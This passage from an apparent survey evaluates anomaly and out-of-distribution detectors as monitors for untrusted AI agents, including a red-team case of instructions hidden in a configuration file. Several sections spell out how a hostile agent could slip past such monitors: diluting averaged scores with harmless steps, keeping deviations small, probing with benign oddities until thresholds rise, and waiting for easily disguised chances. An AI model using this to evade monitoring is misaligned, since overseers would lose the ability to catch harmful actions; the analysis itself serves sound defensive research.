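| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
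| Highway bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector's AUROC fell below 60% on at least one task, and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did worse than guessing on the epidemic task. The two means did better on three tasks, and the range did better on the other two. Using the best detector for each task would give an AUROC between 71% and 89%, but operators would need labelled policies to identify that detector.

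These percentages are also based on very few policies. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. The difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is therefore a single pair.

Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which many papers on language-model agents use as well. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly anomalous, with recall, the share of anomalies that the detector flags:

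F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector can get a high F1 simply by flagging everything if anomalies are common. Its recall is then 1 and its precision equals the share of anomalies, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In the first task π is 0.7, which gives 0.824, the same as the best F1 among the three detectors. The result for the range on the epidemic task is more impressive, at 0.923 against 0.632 for flagging everything.

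One likely reason for the mixed results is that a policy better than the trusted one must differ from it, just as a worse one does. The comparison also uses states that the unknown policy's own actions led to. If the trusted policy never encountered such states in training, its preferred action there may not be a sensible standard.

Pan and colleagues warn that a policy will optimise against a detector included in its training, so the detector needs to be robust to an adversary. Polynomaly does not test this, because all its policies were trained on the flawed reward alone, with no reward or penalty for their distance from the trusted policy.

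Zhong and colleagues' tool for comparing groups of language-model agents applies a similar idea, but uses other agents or other tasks in place of the trusted policy. On three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would have to read an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions to reach a confirmed case of cheating, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. On the third benchmark, the revealing commands made up only 2% of the agent's actions. The ranking saves reviewers effort, but it would not help with an agent that takes a seriously harmful action only once.

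### Faults in simulated machines

Most work on out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning studies a sound policy in an environment that goes wrong, rather than a policy that behaves badly. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment behaves. They argue that earlier tests were unrealistic because they usually used noise that was independent from one step to the next. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, distorts every image in the same way.

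They trained agents with independent noise already present. At a random moment in each test episode they made the noise correlated over time, without making it stronger. In one version, each noise value Y depended on the value one step earlier, plus a new random term ε:

Yₜ = φ Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

PEDM, which predicts each state from the previous state and action, was the strongest earlier method. Its AUROC was 0.51 when the observations were only this noise, because it tests each step separately and no single step was unusual.

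Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to isolation forests, which split the data at random until each case stands alone, with unusual cases needing fewer splits. The forests are trained only on normal data. On the pure noise test DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89, and it beat the other detectors in 28 of 30 settings where noise disturbed a control task. It still performed poorly on a simulated robot arm when the noise altered the arm's actual state, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70.

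The detectors ranked differently on older tests with abrupt faults. For severe faults in a pole-balancing task, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. DEXTER usually did better on minor faults. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

They also added up scores over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). If Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Ā the average score on normal data, the running total is

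Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

The running total of scores stays low while they vary around their normal average, but climbs if they stay slightly above it for long enough. With a threshold set to raise an alarm in 1% of normal episodes, DEXTER needed 20 steps on average to detect the one-step correlation in the pure noise test. PEDM, with its scores added up the same way, never detected it. Adding up scores helps only if the individual scores contain some signal. The paper mentions the danger of attackers who use disturbances correlated over time, but all of its test noise was generated at random.

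Mittag and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in OOD-RL-Bench. Their eight detectors were PEDM, Mahalanobis distance, CUSUM, a density estimate, reconstruction error, disagreement among several predictive models, statistics over a window of recent steps, and Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar trajectories drift apart. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of a simulated lunar lander, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. The faults began at step 166 of 500.

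| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps until its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shift to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
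| Engine control sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Faults that put strange values into the readings were easy to detect. Faults that changed how the lander moved were harder, and the hardest was one that occurred only during a particular action. These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of eight detectors for that fault, chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all nine faults, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.495 for CUSUM to 0.874 for PEDM.

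The last column matters for the fourth premise, that flags come early enough to act on. Each run had 334 steps left when the fault began, and a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps. PEDM ranked the enlarged movements very well but raised the alarm very late, because the researchers had set its threshold at the highest score in a sample of normal steps. Window statistics ranked the same fault almost as well (0.899) and raised the alarm after 27 steps.

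Larger faults were also easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when the lander moved 15% further than normal at each step, and 0.93 when it moved 120% further. Unlike a mechanical fault, an agent that wants to do harm can choose a smaller deviation and keep it up for longer, if a small one serves its purpose.

A detector can also score well just because the benchmark's faults always come late in a run. Scores from Lyapunov divergence rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, and on clean runs they separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Their average AUROC for detecting faults was 0.90, but it fell to 0.54, close to chance, when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty steps only with clean steps from the same point in the run.

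All nine faults come from outside the policy, so these tests differ greatly from monitoring an untrusted agent. PEDM, the best detector of faults on this benchmark, takes the agent's action as given and predicts what the world will do next. If a hostile agent steers the lander into a building and the engines respond normally, each prediction can be accurate and every score low, in which case PEDM would miss the crash until it happened.

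### Language-model agents and detectors fitted to normal runs

Some detectors for language-model agents learn from normal runs alone, so they don't need a list of known dangers. Others do need one, because they also learn from labelled examples of anomalies.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) began with three standard outlier detectors. An embedding model turned each step of a run into a vector, and the detectors scored the average of those vectors. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. In a telecoms task about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, for example, the altered run also searched for new applications to download. Advani asked GPT-5 for steps that were plausible in form but wrong in meaning, and did not ask it to fool a detector.

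Three detectors were tested on 836 undisguised anomalies and 1,000 normal runs. The best, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct normal cases), had an F1 of 0.69, while flagging every run would have given about 0.63. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal cases, reached 0.55, and an isolation forest reached 0.53. The flags from these two were no better than random picks, since 45% and 43% of the runs they flagged were anomalies, compared with 46% of all runs.

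Advani blames the averaging, and a little algebra shows why. Let m be the average vector of n normal steps and b the vector of one bad step. After the bad step is added, the average is

(n m + b) / (n + 1) = m + (b − m) / (n + 1)

With four normal steps and one bad one, the average moves a fifth of the way towards the bad step, and with nineteen normal steps it moves only a twentieth. Normal runs on different tasks can easily differ from one another by more than that. The mean distance in Polynomaly has the same weakness. An agent could also exploit this weakness with very little effort by doing more harmless work around the harmful step.

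Advani's own detector processes the steps in order. Advani trained it on 5,752 good runs to reconstruct the sequence of steps and to match each run to its own task rather than another run's. Its F1 was 0.88 on one source of runs and 0.94 on the other. The training data contained no anomalies, but Advani chose the alarm threshold using further examples from GPT-5, so the result depends on knowing what kind of anomaly to expect. The detector still did worse on longer runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

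On two outside collections, the detector caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so these figures measure only recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from records of normal tool calls. It arranges the tools into levels by the order in which normal runs use them, then cuts the runs into short units. It flags a new run as anomalous if the run contains an unknown unit. If the order is familiar, a language model checks the content. The model has already summarised the circumstances in which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics, and it judges whether the new run fits them.

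The researchers tested this on two agents, one that refers patients to clinics and one that handles a company's purchase requests. Each had 300 abnormal runs. In half of these, the agent used a new sequence of tools, which the researchers provoked with improper tasks, such as a search for sensitive files, or with malicious replies from a tool. In the other half, the agent used a familiar sequence with the wrong content. For example, the clinic agent might send a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Results varied with the language model inside the system, so the table gives the range over five models.

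| Agent | Missed, new sequence | Missed, familiar sequence with wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic referrals | 7 to 10 of 150 | 1 to 13 of 150 |
| Purchase requests | 0 of 150 | 20 to 86 of 150 |

The purchasing agent follows a strict order of steps, so any departure from it stood out. A purchase that went through the wrong division but followed the usual steps was much easier to miss. This error resembles the payment to an outdated account, except that here the record contained enough information to reveal the mistake. An adversary that knew these results would keep to the usual order of steps.

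Of these tests, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) inside a technology company came closest to involving disguise. The attackers targeted an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, hiding instructions in a configuration file it would read. In some runs, this made the agent write its report before checking its findings. In others, it replaced a reference to some code with a script that opened an outside connection. Neither attack contained obviously malicious text. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such runs. That is a good result on a production system, but TraceAegis's first check is designed to detect changes in the order of steps, and there is no reported sign that the attackers adjusted their methods to avoid it.

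### Detectors trained on labelled anomalies

TrajAD belongs to the other group. Liu and colleagues created its anomalies by introducing a mistake into one step of a correct run and having a language model continue from there. About a third of the resulting runs fail at the task, a third waste effort on loops and detours, and a third continue when the agent should have stopped. These are the errors of an incompetent agent, and many would do no harm beyond wasting time.

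This training raised a four-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs) from 70.4% to 81.8%. A model twice the size did no better than the smaller one when neither had the training. The trained model also identified the faulty step and its content in 53.8% of cases, while every untrained model did so in less than 10%.

Liu and colleagues then left one domain, tasks in simulated physical surroundings, out of the training data. Detection in that domain fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the share of correctly located errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. So the detector does carry over to unfamiliar tasks. However, the errors in those tasks were still of the same three kinds and came from the same procedure, so the result is weak evidence about a danger nobody has listed.

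A detector trained on labelled data can also learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on runs in which an attacker had tampered with the inputs or outputs of tools. A classifier that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.90 when Zavrak split the runs at random into training and test data. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when no task appeared in both sets, because much of the higher score had come from recognising the tasks. Adding the text of the calls and responses raised the AUROC on new tasks to 0.89, and a simpler classifier on the same text reached 0.975.

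Even that may slightly overstate how well the method works. The normal runs came from eight language models, while the attacked runs all came from a single model, probably one of those eight, so a classifier could score somewhat better by recognising that model's style.

### Rare attacks and unfamiliar settings

Most of these test sets contain far more anomalies than operators would meet in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and TraceAegis, and finds that anomalies make up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. The share matters because precision depends on it. If a share π of runs are attacks,

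precision = π × recall / ( π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate )

One detector in that paper had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. TraceAegis would also be much less precise if attacks were rare. Its best result on purchase requests was an F1 of 0.936, which corresponds to a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of about 6% on a test set that was half anomalies. If only 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would drop from 94% to about 24%, even though the agent's normal work follows a fixed procedure.

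Switching to a different benchmark reduced performance even more. The researchers trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs with labelled attacks, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of these detectors had scored 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, superficial content such as a fixed attack phrase was enough to separate the classes, but that content didn't help separate them in the other benchmark.

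A language model that checked each action against the user's request, with no training on either benchmark, did far better on AgentDojo, reaching an AUROC of 0.930. But at a 2% attack rate, its standard decision rule would have a precision of about 0.10, meaning that only about one in ten of its alarms would be a real attack. The paper tested this monitor, its own detectors and a reimplementation of one published design, so it does not establish that TrajAD or Trajectory Guard would fail in the same way. Its results do show that a near-perfect score on a single benchmark is poor evidence of how a detector will perform elsewhere.

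Only one of the eleven evaluations, for a detector called Praetor, includes attackers who adapt to the defence. The audit's own experiments assume an attacker who has no access to the detector and does not try to evade it.

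## What happens when inputs are optimised against the detector

Tests on undisguised behaviour provide little evidence about the third premise, that an agent cannot remove the difference between dangerous and normal behaviour without giving up more than it would accept. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have spent years altering pictures to get them past detectors. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows which detector the altered pictures must get past. Detectors that do well on unaltered pictures have usually failed against such attacks, and some have done far worse than guessing.

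### Knowledge, budget and direction

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defenders trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector's parameters and can calculate its score for any picture. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) also considers query access, where the attacker can submit pictures to a system and see its outputs but not its inner workings.

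The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change a picture. A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, which leaves the subject of the picture unchanged. Without a budget, an attacker could replace a picture of a house number with a picture of a horse, which a detector fitted to animals should accept.

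An attacker can alter an out-of-distribution image so that the detector misses it, or alter an in-distribution image so that the detector raises a false alarm. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that both attacks can have severe consequences. A hostile agent would mainly want to evade detection, though false alarms could also be useful to it.

For a foreign picture x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

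minimise s(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here s is the OOD score, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and ε is the budget. To make a normal picture look foreign, the attacker maximises the same score. This is fairly easy with perfect knowledge. The gradient of the score gives, for each number in the picture, whether increasing it would raise or lower the score. The attacker moves every number a small step in the useful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and ten steps are often enough.

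An attack of this kind can push the AUROC far below 50%, because the attacker exploits the information in the score. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) gives an example in which normal pictures typically scored about 1,000 and foreign ones about 2,800. After a small change to its pixels, a foreign picture of an aeroplane scored about 600, which made it look more normal than a typical normal picture. If the attacker does this to every foreign picture, the foreign picture scores lower in nearly every comparison with a normal one, and the AUROC approaches zero.

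Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because the detector would then accept unaltered pictures from outside the training distribution. Flagging suspiciously low scores as well as high ones would not help much either, since the attacker can stop before the score gets too low. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a detector based on probability density stopped once a picture looked more normal than half of the training pictures.

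*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) measured both directions of attack. The tests used a vision transformer, a large type of image network, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and eight other datasets as foreign data. The attack took ten steps with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | No attack | Foreign pictures altered | Normal pictures altered | Both altered |
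|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |

Altering both sets effectively doubles the budget, so the last column is the harshest test. The column for foreign pictures is closest to an agent disguising its own harmful acts. In that column, Mahalanobis distance fell from nearly perfect detection to no better than guessing.

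### Ten detectors and what it cost to pass them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. This is a narrower task than OOD detection, but several of the methods work in the same way as OOD scores, by measuring density or uncertainty. The researchers recorded how much each attack had to change the original picture, which shows how much harder each detector made the attack.

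The first attack ignored the detectors but was stronger than those in most of the original papers. Against it, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors had believed. One, which read the classifier's hidden layers, caught 99% of pictures from simple attacks but only 81% from the stronger one, with a false positive rate of 28%. Another estimated the density of the last hidden layer's values. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered pictures had a higher density than the originals, although the attack was not designed to raise it. A statistical test for whether two sets of pictures come from the same source failed even with 10,000 altered pictures.

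Other detectors passed this first test but failed when the attack was designed to evade them too. Two of them were networks trained to recognise altered pictures, and they caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner included these detectors in the attack, every attempt succeeded. The average distance between the altered picture and the original rose only about 10%, from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with one and 2.31 with the other. The density detector did better on digits, raising the distance to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice that something is wrong with the picture.

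The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it largely failed, and the detector caught 60% of the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner realised that gradient descent handled their attack objective badly. With a better objective, 98% of attempts succeeded, so the first attack alone would have led them to badly overestimate the detector. The attacker had to change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much as before, but people still couldn't see the difference. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

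One detector worked on images of digits because those images have blank borders, where attacks tend to leave faint marks. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged, and the signal did not exist at all in CIFAR-10. The detector relied on an incidental feature of existing attacks, much as some detectors of hijacked agents rely on a fixed attack phrase. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known property that adversarial examples must have and ordinary images lack.

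Keeping the detector's details secret from the attacker did not help much. To simulate limited knowledge, the researchers split the training data in half, trained one copy of a detector on each half, and attacked the second copy using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without a detector. For the density detector on digits, they gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from that 5%, and the attack still worked without extra distortion.

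### Foreign pictures and larger models

Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors designed for out-of-distribution images. The first, ODIN, refines the softmax score. The second, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to assign equal probability to every class on synthetic images from the edge of the normal data. Both used CIFAR-10 as normal data, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of images from each out-of-distribution dataset, and the calibrated classifier detected 83.5% of those from ImageNet.

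Both detectors flag an image as out-of-distribution when the classifier has low confidence in its label. To evade them, the attacker only had to alter an out-of-distribution image so that the classifier confidently assigned it to a randomly chosen class, such as "cat". The table shows the share of these altered images that the detectors missed.

| Source of the foreign pictures | ODIN, budget 8/255 | ODIN, budget 16/255 | Calibrated classifier, 8/255 | Calibrated classifier, 16/255 |
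|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12, another photograph collection | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN's good result on random noise depended on the network. With a different one, it missed nearly all of the altered noise. The calibrated classifier did better, and its miss rate did not approach 100% even when the researchers removed the budget. They suspected that the network was giving the attack uninformative gradients, which would make it hard to attack by this method without making it secure. Carlini and Wagner had overcome a similar obstacle with a better objective, so the 47% figure may reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the detector.

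By 2022, large networks pretrained on huge datasets had become very good at OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, a hard pairing because the pictures look alike, the best detectors slightly outperformed people, whose AUROC was about 96%. Networks that recognise what pictures show this well could plausibly be harder to fool too. Fort tested this by altering 128 foreign pictures over 30 steps, and compared the detectors at a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

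| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, foreign pictures altered |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the normal data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. CLIP is a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, and the CLIP detector checks whether a picture matches the names of normal classes better than those of foreign ones. An operator would have learned almost nothing from a detector's ordinary AUROC about how it would do under attack. CLIP and the softmax score performed almost equally well before the attack but very differently after it. Mahalanobis distance started slightly ahead of its relative version and ended 30 percentage points behind.

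Detection was no more robust for obvious anomalies than for subtle ones. Images of house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100 images, and Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUROC of 99.4%, but the same attack reduced this to 34.5%.

Two of Fort's results are more encouraging. Averaging the scores of two networks, both using relative Mahalanobis distance, kept the AUROC at 78.6% under attack, compared with about 69% for either network alone. Giving the attacker fewer numbers to alter helped even more, at least with a budget this small. Fort's network enlarges CIFAR pictures from 32 pixels wide to 384 before processing them. In the main experiment, the attacker altered the enlarged version, which contains 144 times as many numbers as the original. When the attacker had to alter the original instead, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%.

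### Attacks that ignore the detector

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that operators can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. They altered normal pictures so that the classifier mislabelled them, then measured how well each detector separated the altered pictures from the originals. The attacks targeted only the classifier, which is the easy case for the detectors because the attacker knows nothing about them.

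Most detectors failed anyway. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, twelve of the 16 had an AUROC below 6%, and nine of those were below 1%. This is probably because PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, until the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer than it usually is in a right one. Detectors that use confidence then score the altered image as extremely normal.

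Mahalanobis distance was an exception, with an AUROC of 99.95%, and its relative version reached 95.2%, but this success depended on the attack. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, reduced Mahalanobis distance to 49.2%, and no detector scored above 66% against it. Experiments by Fort and by Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can defeat the Mahalanobis score by targeting it directly. Those experiments used different networks and pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 99.95% isn't evidence of resistance to an adversary.

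OSAD is a detector whose developers tested it only with attacks on its classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack and measured an AUROC of 81.3%. When they used the same budget to attack the detector itself, the AUROC was 54.4%.

A detector tested only on attacks that ignore it has not been tested against an adversary. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) report that their detector had the best average AUROC of those they compared on such attacks. They also report that when an attack targeted their detector, 86% to 99% of pictures were both misclassified and unflagged. They deserve credit for running and publishing the second test, since the audit of detectors for hijacked agents found that many developers don't.

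Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector test it with a strong attack that minimises a function which is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. They also ask for the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, since overall accuracy can make a useless detector look good. Lorenz and colleagues put adaptive attacks at the top of their list of tests, but they don't believe that resisting them is the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That is fair if the detector's job is to notice a new kind of animal or a dirty lens, but a safeguard against a hostile agent has to resist adaptive attacks.

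### What carries over to an agent

None of these experiments involved an agent. An agent's situation differs from that of someone who alters pixels, and in some respects its task is easier.

An agent has no pixel budget (a limit on how much an attacker may change an image), so it can use any series of actions that produces the result it wants. An agent that wants to copy a customer database to an outside server can do so in one transfer or in forty, on a quiet night or during a scheduled backup. Sehwag and colleagues tested an attack without a pixel budget by designing signs that a traffic-sign system would mistake for real ones. The printed signs fooled the system 95.2% of the time. The system was a classifier without an OOD detector, but the experiment shows how well a physical attack can work when the attacker is free to design the whole object.

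On the other hand, any combination of pixel values is a valid picture, whereas most random changes to a computer command produce an error. Pixels also allow tiny adjustments that add up, but an agent has to choose between whole actions, with no gradient to show which choice would lower the detector's score. Fort's result with small pictures suggests that having fewer things to adjust could protect a detector. An agent can adjust much less in a log that records only the names of tools than in one that includes its written reasoning. However, the shorter log may also omit what makes an act dangerous.

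The agent's actions must also still achieve its aim. An image attacker can disguise a picture of a house number without losing anything, because it remains a picture of a house number after a small change to its pixels. Some harmful acts, however, have a feature that the agent can't remove without giving up the harm. If an agent wants to steal money from a company, the money has to reach an account that the company does not normally pay. If the detector covers account numbers, the agent would first need to make the new account look ordinary, perhaps by registering it as a supplier and sending it small payments for several months. This may be possible, but it takes time and gives people more chances to notice. Premise 3 is most plausible for harms of this kind, and much less plausible for harms that the agent can carry out in dozens of equivalent ways.

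An agent may not know the detector's parameters, but this gives operators only limited protection. Carlini and Wagner's attacker needed only a small sample of similar data. An agent may have better data, because the reference behaviour often consists of the agent's own past runs. If it still behaves as it did in those runs, it can generate new examples of normal behaviour at will and compare its plans with them.

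How well an attack transfers from one detector to another varies widely. In tests on detectors of AI-generated pictures, *RAID* (2025) found that attacks transferred mostly between detectors from the same family of network designs, while *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack that defeated three detectors even though it was computed without using any of them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacks made against other detectors reduced the AUROC of their own specially trained detector only from 94.3% to 86.5% at worst. An agent that guesses the wrong type of detector could well fail to evade the one it faces.

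An attacker who doesn't know how a detector works can also use trial and error to find inputs that fool it. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service this way, with no access to its network. They made all 30 of their harmless test pictures register as explicit, violent or otherwise objectionable, using 3,000 queries on average. But the service returned a confidence score for each query and did nothing to stop them. An agent might get no scores and see only whether somebody intervenes. If each harmful attempt had a 20% chance of raising an alarm that a person investigates, the agent would have about a 0.1% chance of making 30 attempts without an investigation.

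However, a careful agent could test the detector with odd but harmless actions instead of harmful ones, and see whether anyone reacts. With a false positive rate of 5%, the operators already see many such alarms and have little reason to treat one more as hostile. The attack on the moderation service aimed to waste human moderators' time with harmless pictures. An agent could similarly produce harmless oddities until the operators raise the threshold or refit the detector with those oddities included in the reference behaviour. A harmful act that resembles them would then be more likely to get through.

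Image experiments usually report an average over pictures that the attacker did not choose. An agent can choose what harm to do and when, so it can wait for a case that is easy to disguise. If it has a good copy of the detector, a detector with a 47% miss rate gives the operators little protection, because the agent will act only when it expects to be missed. Without such a copy, an agent can't tell which cases the detector will miss, and it may get only one attempt. It would then face a 53% chance of being flagged, which could be enough to deter it if the operators would shut it down for it.

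## Detectors built to resist evasion, and what they guarantee

Researchers have tried to make detectors harder to evade by training them on disguised examples, calculating how far any small change to an input can move the score, and averaging the score over random noise. Some of these detectors come with a mathematical proof that no later attack can overturn, but the proof covers only small changes to an input, and an agent can choose a completely different action.

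### Training on disguised examples

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it, so that it learns from the altered pictures. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* applied this idea to OOD detection in 2020 with a method called ALOE. It extends outlier exposure and repeats three steps:

1. For each normal picture in a batch, find the small change that makes the network least confident in the correct class.
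2. For each foreign picture, find the small change that moves the network's probabilities furthest from an even spread over the classes.
3. Adjust the network so that it labels the altered normal pictures correctly and spreads its probabilities evenly on the altered foreign ones.

As a formula, the training solves

minimise over θ: E_normal[ max_δ −log F_θ(x + δ)_y ] + λ · E_foreign[ max_δ H(u, F_θ(x + δ)) ]

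θ stands for the network's weights, F_θ for its class probabilities, y for the correct class and δ for a change within the budget. H(u, ·) is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution u, and it is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The constant λ, which the researchers set to 0.5, determines how much the foreign pictures count relative to the normal ones.

The tests of ALOE used CIFAR-10 as the normal data, with both normal and foreign pictures altered by up to 1/255. The table gives the average AUROC of the softmax score over six foreign datasets.

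| Training method | No attack | Both altered |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training on normal pictures only | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus unaltered foreign pictures | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% |

The ODIN score raised ALOE's result under attack to 92.7%, compared with 34.3% for outlier exposure with the same score. The protection weakened as the budget grew. At 4/255, the AUROC was 78.8%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures also accepted 78% of the foreign ones. On CIFAR-100, a budget of 1/255 was enough to lower the AUROC from 85.8% to 66.6%.

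These figures come from an attack of only ten steps, and a stronger attack might lower them. Stronger attacks did lower the scores of two similar defences, ACET and ATOM, the latter by the same five researchers as ALOE. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) noticed that such training can make a network's output flat around out-of-distribution images, which leaves an ordinary attack with no gradient to follow. So they ran up to 500 steps from several starting points, including a low-contrast version of each image, and added an attack that needs no gradient. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, ATOM's AUROC on images of house numbers fell from 94.4% to 24.1%, and ACET's fell from 99.3% to 4.6%. Meinke and colleagues had retrained both models for this test,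 but the original models did even worse.

### Bounding the score over a whole neighbourhood

Certified detection proves that no change up to a stated size can disguise an out-of-distribution input, something a failed attack cannot show. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained such proofs with interval bound propagation, which calculates the effect of all permitted changes at once.

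The calculation replaces each number x in a picture with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, then passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value combines the highest a with the lowest b, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. Its smallest is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9. The next layer then works with the interval from 0.9 to 1.9. For a whole layer with weights W, offsets b and activation function σ, the upper limits are

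upper_k = σ( W⁺ · upper_{k−1} + W⁻ · lower_{k−1} + b )

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping "upper" and "lower" gives the lower limits. At the last layer, the intervals limit how far any class's logit can exceed the others, and therefore how confident the classifier can become.

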